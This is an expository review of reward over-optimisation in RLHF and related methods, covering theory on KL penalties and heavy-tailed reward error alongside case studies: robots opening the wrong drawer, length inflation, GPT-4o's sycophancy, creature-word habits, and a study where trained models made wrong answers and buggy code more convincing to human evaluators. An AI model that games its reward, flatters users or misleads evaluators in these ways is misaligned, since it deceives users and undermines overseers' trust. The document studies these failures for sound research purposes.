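The DPO loss always falls as the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens, just as an ordinary reward model's does. The IPO loss is lowest at a gap of exactly 1 and rises beyond it, while the SLiC loss stops falling once the gap reaches 1. Models trained with IPO stayed closest to their starting model and over-optimised least, which suggests that very wide gaps are part of the problem. But SLiC did about as badly as DPO, so removing the incentive to keep widening the gap was not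 enough to prevent over-optimisation.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the remaining problem to responses that are missing from the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains one judgement that the first beats the second and one that the second beats the first. The DPO loss is lowest when the gap between these two is zero. A policy that gives each of them half the probability achieves this minimum, but so does one that gives them equal, tiny probabilities and puts nearly everything on the third response, which nobody has judged.

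Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so they leave far more scores undetermined. To test whether training moves probability onto unseen responses, the team built a toy task in which a small network chose a path through a tree, and trained the network on a single preference between two paths. All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability onto paths that appeared in neither the demonstrations nor the preference. In ordinary RLHF, the policy has to generate an overrated response before the reward model can reinforce it, whereas in direct training the same network is both policy and scorer, so an arbitrary score for an unseen response also gives that response an arbitrary probability.

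In direct training, the model with 1 billion parameters moved furthest from its starting point and began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest model was least affected. In the earlier Gao experiments, enlarging the policy made little difference to over-optimisation, but enlarging the reward model reduced it. Direct training enlarges both together, which helps to explain why the results differ.

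The reinforcement learning formula fitted these curves surprisingly well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well. With 256 test posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the data could hardly distinguish two curves this similar. The data do show the rise and fall in a setting with no separate proxy. The team saw similar trends with a different model and with Anthropic's dialogue data.

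### Robots that open the wrong drawer

In the experiments so far, over-optimisation eventually appeared as a fall in quality. The robotics study *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) describes damage that a rising success rate can hide. The team trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a learned model that estimates from eight camera frames whether a robot has carried out an instruction. Training ran for 40 rounds of 126 attempts. As a control, the team trained identical policies on the simulator's record of task completion, then tested all the policies on 512 fixed starting situations.

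| Outcome | Share before training | Average Robometer score before training | Share after training on Robometer | Share after training on true completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the middle drawer | 17.2% | 0.64 | 27.4% | 31.1% |
| Opens the upper drawer instead | 14.1% | 0.61 | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | about 0.18 | 47.6% | 53.2% |

Training on Robometer, a learned reward, raised success by 10.2 percentage points but also raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. RoboReward-8B, another learned reward, had much the same effect. Training on true completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. The pattern also held on a physical robot. In 120 trials per condition, the wrong-drawer rate was 24.2% for policies trained on Robometer and 10.0% for those trained on completion. With so few trials, the true difference could be from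 about 4 to 25 points.

Robometer scored a random success above a failed attempt that opened the upper drawer only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A developer could have missed this with the two usual checks. Success was rising, and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure of any kind 85% of the time, but most of those failures achieved little and were easy to recognise.

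The scores in the table explain why both outcomes grew. Under weak optimisation with a KL penalty, the share $p_c$ of an outcome $c$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp_c}{dt} = p_c\,\big(\text{average score of } c - \text{average score of all attempts}\big),$$

where $t$ is again the reciprocal of the penalty weight. This is the earlier covariance formula, with a true reward of 1 for the outcome in question and 0 for everything else. The overall average was 0.32, so successes and wrong-drawer failures were both well above it. Robometer did not have to rank the wrong drawer above the right one. It was enough that the wrong drawer scored better than the feeble attempts that it replaced.

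Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to make predictions about a second task before training on it. The robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from one of the two positions. The team therefore predicted that wrong-cube stacks would become more common only when a similarly coloured decoy was in the favoured position. The rate of wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement. In the two other arrangements it fell from 18% to zero, and the success rate reached 88% and 84%.

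The comparison of average scores was correct in all nine studies, seven of which had predictions made in advance. It needs only a few hundred attempts by the untrained policy, but somebody must already know which failure to look for. The team also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, they returned every object not named in the instruction to its original place, rendered the images again and scored the new images with Robometer. Moving the decoy then earned no reward, and wrong stacks disappeared in the arrangement where they had multiplied.

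Whether the drawer policy was over-optimised depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. If a success is worth 1, an ordinary failure 0 and a wrong drawer $-c$, training changed the average value by $0.102 - 0.109c$, which is negative once $c$ exceeds about 0.94. Training was therefore worthwhile if opening the wrong drawer does little harm, as in a search for a sock, but may not have been if the search is for medicines. In a more restricted experiment, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that shaped its movements. When training concentrated on the highest-scoring patterns, wrong-drawer failures became dominant and success fell in both runs, as it typically does under over-optimisation.

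### Legal answers without a verdict

Sahoo and Shenk report a far steeper collapse in *Better Call Reward* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. The reward was hand-written rather than learned, so there were no judgements to overfit. It counted citations, legal jargon and words, compared each count with the starting model's average, and added the results with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, giving no credit for correct answers.

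On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% before training to 7.2% after. Almost all of the loss came from missing answers. The prompt asked the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and the share of responses that did so fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Of the 35 or so responses that still gave an answer, 65.7% were right, compared with 55.6% before training, but this sample is too small to be good evidence of whether the model kept its legal ability.

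The length limit probably caused much of the collapse. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but the reward for length kept growing up to about 308 words. Average length rose from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half, so many responses hit the limit before reaching the final line. Sahoo and Shenk prove that leaving out the answer does not lower a policy's score under such a reward, but they acknowledge that the cut-off might account for part or all of the collapse. Retesting the trained model with a higher limit would show how much the cut-off contributed. Sahoo and Shenk also trained with only one random seed.

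Accuracy showed no early improvement. On a smaller set of 84 questions, it was 50%, 44% and 33% at steps 15, 30 and 45 of 476, while the proxy reward rose. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007 nats, which seems far too small to explain this drop. By a standard inequality, a divergence of $D$ nats can change the probability of any event by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, here about 6 percentage points. The log most likely records divergence per token rather than per response, so these figures should not be plotted on the same axis as those from the Gao experiments.

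The size of the collapse also depends on how missing answers are scored. The headline accuracy counts them as wrong. Sahoo and Shenk also used a second score, which gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Based on the reported rates, this score on the test questions was 0.10 before training and about 0.03 afterwards. It was already low before training because the starting model answered nearly every question but was wrong on 40% of them.

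## Cases in language models: length, flattery and goblins

In the robotics and legal experiments, researchers could check the proxy reward against a count of opened drawers or correct verdicts. Chatbot developers seldom have such a count, and they have often discovered a faulty reward only after someone noticed odd behaviour and traced it to the reward.

### Longer answers

Researchers noticed early on that RLHF makes answers longer, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from length in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to questions, Stack contains technical forum answers ranked by votes, and RLCD contains good and deliberately bad replies written by a language model.

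The team grouped answers by length, in bins 20 tokens wide, and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. A policy that had only learned to write longer answers would show no gain within bins. Dividing the average gain within bins by the overall gain therefore gives the share of the overall gain that length does not explain.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO, tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
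| Share of the reward gain that length does not explain | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, PPO rewarded only for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Training pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

On WebGPT and Stack, answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so few length groups contained both. A stronger KL penalty kept the WebGPT answers much shorter. With that penalty, the share not explained by length was 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. The Stack answers were already near the length limit, so there was less to gain from making them longer.

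In the run shown in the table's fourth row, the team used no reward model and rewarded the policy only for getting close to a target length. It did about as well as ordinary PPO. The judges were language models used in place of people, and they may favour long answers. That cannot fully explain the result, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, although those answers averaged 141 tokens and the length-trained policy's only 118. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to write more descriptive answers to reach the target.

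The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly, yet the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length. Most training pairs received similar scores for both answers. Where the scores clearly differed, the longer answer usually scored higher, even if the shorter one was labelled as better. Balancing the Stack data so that longer answers no longer won more often reduced the correlation from 0.55 to −0.09. A policy trained on the new reward model wrote only 148 tokens on average, and the judges preferred its answers to those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. This is good evidence that the preference data caused the length bias on Stack. Balancing the RLCD data only reduced the correlation to 0.62, so the bias there must have had another source too.

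These reward models scored a rough sign of quality as if it were quality itself, but the experiments do not show over-optimisation. Policies trained with the stronger KL penalty won only 43% to 45% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO policies. If ordinary training had continued well past the point where quality peaked, the stronger penalty should have improved the answers. The judges' own bias towards longer answers is unlikely to explain the RLCD result, because there the policy with the stronger penalty wrote slightly longer answers and still lost.

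Length also distorts the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a correction for length that raised the correlation between AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, and human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The paper concludes that length explains most of the apparent gain from RLHF in chat. That conclusion fits the results on WebGPT and RLCD better than those on Stack.

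Some recent reward models are instead biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school maths problems with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded correct answer almost three times as long. None of the five chose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often at both lengths, as an unbiased model would. An older model did no better than chance with the short correct answers but usually chose the padded ones. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and had apparently overcorrected.

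Policies can still become wordy. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with ordinary RLHF and with a version that scaled down the reward for long answers. The second policy gained as much reward as the first with far fewer tokens on average, so a large part of the extra text was unnecessary.

But penalising length can cause another fault. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with penalties of 0, 4 and 8 reward points per 100 tokens, repeating each run four times. The penalty shortened the answers, but the policy also expressed more confidence and got more open-ended factual questions wrong. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed during training, so the penalty caused the change. The reward model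 was one of the five that Fein and colleagues had tested, all of which preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hedged one. A policy penalised for length can therefore get more reward by dropping its hedges. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training, and found that none had enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias without shifting the problem elsewhere.

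### Persuasive answers that are no more accurate

A reward model that cannot check an answer may reward a convincing argument for it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on this kind of reward leads models to mislead people too. In two of their three set-ups, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its choice. The reward model was trained on general Chatbot Arena votes in one set-up and on people's ratings of answers and arguments of this kind in the other. In the third, a coding model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest of a problem's tests. This rule imitated the human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

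The team then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, specialised reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval, percentage points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
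| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the specialised reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. The trained model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less often. Its wrong programs were harder to read but could pass every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's, but it passed the evaluator's first test and the original's failed it.

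The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs, so carelessness does not explain their errors. As a control, the team trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. The same training method worked with a better reward, which is evidence that the imperfect rewards caused the problem.

In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the result. They found that the training code cut each story to its first few hundred tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. In a check using GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story at all. A policy trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, though it can still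 learn to sound correct. In the replication, trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model. The proxy reward rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

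They blame the reward hacking entirely on the missing text. But when they kept the new model and removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy learned so little, but the change of model or prompting must account for part of the difference in reward hacking. They did not test the specialised reward model or repeat the human study. For programming, they found that the code had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they did not rerun the training.

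The original researchers said the reward model's limited view was deliberate, since human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. But those judges had other aids that the reward model lacked. The human results are still evidence that training with a reward model that cannot check facts can make errors more convincing, but they are weak evidence about how often this happens in ordinary RLHF, where developers would try to give both models the text they need. The fault is a misspecified reward, because more comparisons made without the story would not have taught the reward model which answers were right.

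### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Training had combined several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

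OpenAI's usual pre-release checks did not catch the problem. Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and a small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' positive response. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

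In its "early assessment", OpenAI said it believed that the update's changes, which also included better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the primary reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

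A weighted sum with invented numbers shows how this could happen without either signal getting worse. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on user ratings. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, flattery lowers the total by 0.14. If that weight drops to 60%, flattery raises the total by 0.02, and training starts to make it more likely. OpenAI published neither the real weights nor a comparison with a model trained without the ratings, so its account is plausible but untested.

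The ratings were a misspecified measure of what OpenAI wanted, because people can like an answer that does them no good. The A/B test also relied on users' ratings and choices, so its good result was poor evidence that the new reward was safe. Chandna and colleagues doubt the earlier experiment but accept that optimising for user feedback has led production systems to mislead people. They think optimising for feedback from paid annotators may have different effects.

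### The goblins

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, which ChatGPT users could choose. The reward was meant to encourage playful, enthusiastic language, but it also gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures.

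The first clue came in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time. After a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, a second investigation found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Those figures imply that the rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times as high with the personality as without it.

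OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward scored the outputs that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This figure includes datasets with any positive difference, so it does not measure how large the extra reward was.

Training applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced the habit, because developers reuse model outputs as examples for the next round of imitation. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins many times, and the investigators also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality,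 yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

This is much better causal evidence than OpenAI offered for the GPT-4o update, because the investigators compared how the suspect reward scored similar outputs, and the behaviour was concentrated where that reward applied. The later drop in mentions is weaker evidence. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and removing the source of two thirds of the mentions would have cut the total even if the reward had played no part. A stronger test would train two models that differed only in the Nerdy reward, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. It has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to reduce mentions of goblins.

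The reward was misspecified, because mentioning a creature can be a sign of playful writing without making an answer more useful. It may also have scored the wrong unit, judging single answers rather than many answers together. OpenAI acknowledges that a single goblin can be charming, but repeated mentions become annoying. A reward that scores each answer separately cannot detect this repetition, even if it scores each one accurately.

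### Apologies

An appendix to *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller case. The reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to exploit this and kept apologising until training collapsed.

The team gives one illustrated example and reports neither a count of apologies nor a control run in which apologies earned no extra reward. The explanation is simple and credible, but the example does not show whether the judges preferred apologetic answers or the reward model learned an accidental pattern in its training data. If the judges did prefer them, the labels were at fault; otherwise, more varied comparisons in the training data might have corrected the scores.

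Huang and colleagues give better evidence that a policy's internal activations can differ when it exploits a reward. For each of 100 prompts, they sorted responses by hand into eight that exploited the reward model and eight that did not, then compared the policy's activations. The average similarity was 0.67 among the exploiting responses, 0.75 among the others, and 0.45 between the two groups.

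### Over-optimised or misspecified?

Wang and colleagues classify verbosity and sycophancy as "feature-level exploitation", in which a policy amplifies surface traits that accompany high scores but do not improve an answer. Goblins and apologies fit this description too. The label alone does not show whether the policies were also over-optimised.

Finding out would require measuring the intended result at several points in training. OpenAI did not publish such measurements for GPT-4o or the goblins, and neither did Huang and colleagues for the apologies. OpenAI did track how often goblins appeared during training, but that frequency is not evidence of when users began to mind them.

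Expert testers could have compared checkpoints from different stages of GPT-4o's training run without knowing which was which. If they had liked an intermediate checkpoint best, that would have shown that the final model was over-optimised and that stopping earlier would have helped. If the answers had got worse from the beginning, the mix of rewards was already harmful and needed changing. The published account is consistent with both explanations.

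The apology case looks more like over-optimisation because the run ended in collapse, but the answers may never have improved before that. In the persuasion experiments, Chandna and colleagues plotted accuracy throughout training. In their rerun of the original set-up, accuracy fell somewhat while the proxy reward rose. But the original policy had started at about 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two choices, so the decline is weak evidence of how far a reward of this kind could be optimised on a task the policy could learn.

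## Does limiting the optimisation keep the score reliable?

Human ratings of every checkpoint would show when a training run has gone on too long, but they are expensive. Developers usually limit the optimisation in advance instead, by penalising KL divergence from the starting model. The argument for the penalty has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The reward model is accurate on responses like those in its training data.
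2. A policy with a low KL divergence from the starting model writes responses like those.
3. The scores therefore stay accurate for that policy, so raising them improves its responses.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe limiting the damage from reward-model errors as the penalty's main purpose.

The first premise is reasonable for errors caused by too few comparisons, but it fails when the reward is misspecified. OpenAI's Nerdy reward scored ordinary answers higher if they mentioned goblins. A policy can exploit a fault like that without writing anything unusual, and a penalty only limits how often it does so.

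The second premise assumes that the responses being compared came from the starting model or a similar one. That was mostly true of InstructGPT, but it is less true for a developer who trains a reward model on public comparisons of other companies' chatbots.

The second premise also has a mathematical weakness, because KL divergence is an average over the policy's responses. Suppose the starting model gives a certain response once in 100 million attempts, and the policy gives it once in 1,000. The response has become 100,000 times more likely, and the logarithm of that ratio is 11.5. But it makes up only a thousandth of the policy's responses, so the divergence is about 0.01 nats. By comparison, keeping the better of two samples gives a divergence of 0.19 nats. If the reward model mistakenly scores the rare response at 10,000, the policy's average score rises by 10, with almost no KL penalty.

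### A penalty that acts like early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a reward model of the same size, using several KL penalty strengths. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off earlier. At any given KL divergence, though, the gold reward was the same for every penalty strength, so training without a penalty and stopping at that divergence would have given the same result.

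The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, so it widened the gap between proxy and gold. This is puzzling because a penalty should discourage drift unrelated to the reward, and avoiding that drift might have left more room for changes that improve the answers. The team measured no such benefit, but it warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, so it may not hold for other set-ups.

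PPO limits the size of each step, which also slows how quickly the policy moves away from the starting model. Gao and colleagues report that this indirect limit seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty did, and that they do not know why.

### Rare responses with enormous scores

Whether a reward model mistakenly gives scores as high as 10,000 depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Kwa and colleagues call an error heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as $x$ grows. For example, an error that exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ is heavy-tailed, while a normally distributed error is light-tailed.

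In the table, ordinary responses score about zero and one rare response scores $x$. In each row, the policy gives the rare response with probability $10/x$, which adds 10 to the average score.

| Score $x$ of the rare response | Its new probability | Cost in nats if it began at $1/x^2$ | Cost in nats if it began at $e^{-x}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 10.0 |
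| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

Raising a response from probability $q$ to probability $\alpha$ adds roughly $\alpha \log(\alpha/q)$ to the KL divergence. With the heavy tail, the logarithm grows slowly while $\alpha$ shrinks quickly, so this added divergence disappears. With the exponential tail, the two effects cancel, so it does not. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the score is heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

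If the true value is light-tailed, a policy this close to the starting model can gain almost none of it. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true value stays where it began, which the paper calls "catastrophic Goodhart". The name is a little dramatic, because in the middle row of the table 999 responses in 1,000 are the ones the starting model would have written, and most users would notice no change.

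The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them, since PPO would probably never sample a response that appears once in 100 million attempts. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing.

Light-tailed error can lead to a much better outcome. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the expected true value without limit. The exact solution of the penalised objective shows why. Write $V$ for a response's true value and $X$ for its error. The optimal policy multiplies the response's starting probability by

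$$e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\, e^{X/\beta}.$$

Because $X$ is independent of $V$, the second factor does not change how the policy's true values are distributed. The policy therefore gets as much true reward as it would under a perfect reward model with the same β, but at a greater distance. If $V$ and $X$ are both standard normal and β is 0.5, the policy gains 2 points of true reward at a distance of 4 nats, compared with 2 nats under a perfect reward model.

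Kwa and colleagues prove results similar to those for KL divergence when a system instead accepts any response scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true value returns to its starting level if the independent error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, but grows if the error is sufficiently light-tailed.

### Two reward models with light tails

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The OpenAssistant model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous, but a policy would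 rarely write random tokens.

Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so the team also used an optimisation method to search for token sequences that Starling overrated. The best one scored only about 2.2, and its probability under the Llama model was about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that used it 1% of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03, but its KL divergence from the Llama model would be 13.35 nats. Best-of-n sampling would need about 1.7 million samples to reach the same divergence. In the heavy-tailed example, by contrast, a policy could raise its score by a large amount with almost no KL divergence.

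These tests are reassuring about the two models, but they do not cover every exploit, because the search tried only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. Also, a light-tailed score suggests that the error is light-tailed but does not prove it.

Developers can rule out unlimited scores by capping the reward. Some rewards, such as a pass/fail mark or the fraction of a rubric passed, are already capped. Capping causes problems when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would ignore huge losses if its reward no longer reflected them. A cap also leaves smaller scoring errors in place. In Wahi's example with five outputs, every score lay between 0 and 1, but heavy optimisation still selected a nearly worthless output.

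### When the error depends on quality

If reward models have light-tailed, independent error, over-optimisation should not occur, yet Gao and colleagues observed it repeatedly. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails, because a policy trained towards high errors may also pick up features that make its answers worse. They add that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails, or that a more powerful search might find heavy tails in the open models too.

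An example in a footnote to their paper shows how much the result depends on the error being independent of the true value. True values follow a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but it adds normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to any response whose true value lies between −1 and 1. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. The table shows what happens as the system raises the minimum score it accepts.

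| Lowest score accepted | None | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true value | 0 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The true value rises and then falls, as in the gold-reward experiments. A response that scores above 3 may be excellent, or it may be mediocre with an error that inflates its score. Mediocre responses are so much more common overall that they outnumber excellent ones by about 37 to 1 above that score. The average true value eventually rises slowly back towards 1, the value of the best responses that the reward model scores incorrectly, while the score grows without limit. The footnote incorrectly gives the eventual average as zero.

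*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* classifies such outcomes by what happens to the goal as the required score rises. In the benign case, the score no longer separates the top responses, but the goal still rises towards its maximum. In the weak case, the goal's average never exceeds some level below its maximum. In the strong case, it falls to its minimum. The normally distributed case described earlier, in which quality varies more than error, is benign.

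For heavy-tailed error, the paper constructs a case in which large errors tend strongly to occur on poor responses. The goal averages 1 at the start. If the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, the goal averages about 0.0001 among responses that score above 100. With a lighter tail of $1/x^3$, it averages about 0.000001. The lighter tail does more harm here because a large error is then stronger evidence of a poor response. This single constructed example does not establish a general rule, but it shows that a developer cannot rank reward models by the weight of their error tails alone.

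### The right amount of constraint

Even a very poor proxy can be useful if the system optimises it weakly enough. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a designer who can convey only a limited number of bits of information about what they want. The paper gives conditions under which an agent that perfectly maximises the resulting proxy does far worse than one that acts without any information, unless the number of bits is enormous. The main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes.

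Another theorem, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that maximises its proxy reward minus a KL penalty for departing from the best uninformed policies. Some proxy and penalty strength will make this agent do better than any uninformed policy, however few bits the designer can send, as long as the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. This is unsurprising given the earlier covariance formula, since optimising a proxy that correlates positively with the true reward at the start must help at first.

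The theorem does not identify the proxy or the penalty strength, and the improvement could be tiny. Its baseline is also much lower than the one in RLHF, where the starting model is already useful. Marklund and colleagues list KL penalties and early stopping as practical ways to constrain an agent, but note that both also limit how much good it can do.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. Their premise is plausible, but if it is true, it is also hard to know where to set the limit. Developers can also look for the point by collecting human ratings during training, which works when quality declines gradually and the damage is reversible. Maier and colleagues are mainly worried about systems that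 resist correction, and by the time developers detect a decline in those, it might be too late to fix.

### What other limits guarantee

Researchers have proved guarantees for several alternatives to the KL penalty. Each guarantee needs some information about the true reward.

| Limit | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared penalty | With enough comparisons, the policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well | The judges' choices reflect the true reward, and the model can represent it |
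| Chi-squared penalty on the states an agent visits | A minimum gain in true reward, which may be negative | The developer knows how strongly the proxy and true reward correlate under the starting policy |
| Early stopping by angle | The true reward does not fall during training | The developer knows how far apart the two rewards can be |
| Tuning n in best-of-n | The best number of samples | The developer has true scores for some responses, and the true reward has one peak |

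The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself, where the KL divergence averages its logarithm:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right] - 1.$$

The policy that gives the response scoring 10,000 once in 1,000 attempts has a KL divergence of 0.01 but a chi-squared divergence of 100. The coverage coefficient in the earlier error bound is the square root of $1+\chi^2$, so penalising chi-squared divergence also penalises the factor by which a small average error can grow.

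*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) builds this idea into DPO by changing one line. Its method, χPO, adds the probability ratio to the log probability ratio that DPO uses for scoring. If rewards span a range of 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a rare response 22,000 times more likely, while the best policy under the combined penalty can make it only about 9 times more likely.

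One of the paper's examples shows the benefit of χPO. A safe answer is worth 0.5 and makes up half of the starting model's responses. Two rare answers each make up one response in 20,000, and one of them is worth 1 and the other nothing. With 10,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the reward model may then rate the worthless one as the good one. If it does, DPO with β = 0.01 almost always gives the worthless answer, while χPO gives it about 0.2% of the time. A stronger KL penalty would also work here, since DPO with β = 0.1 gives the worthless answer only about 1.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate example to show a case where no KL penalty works well.

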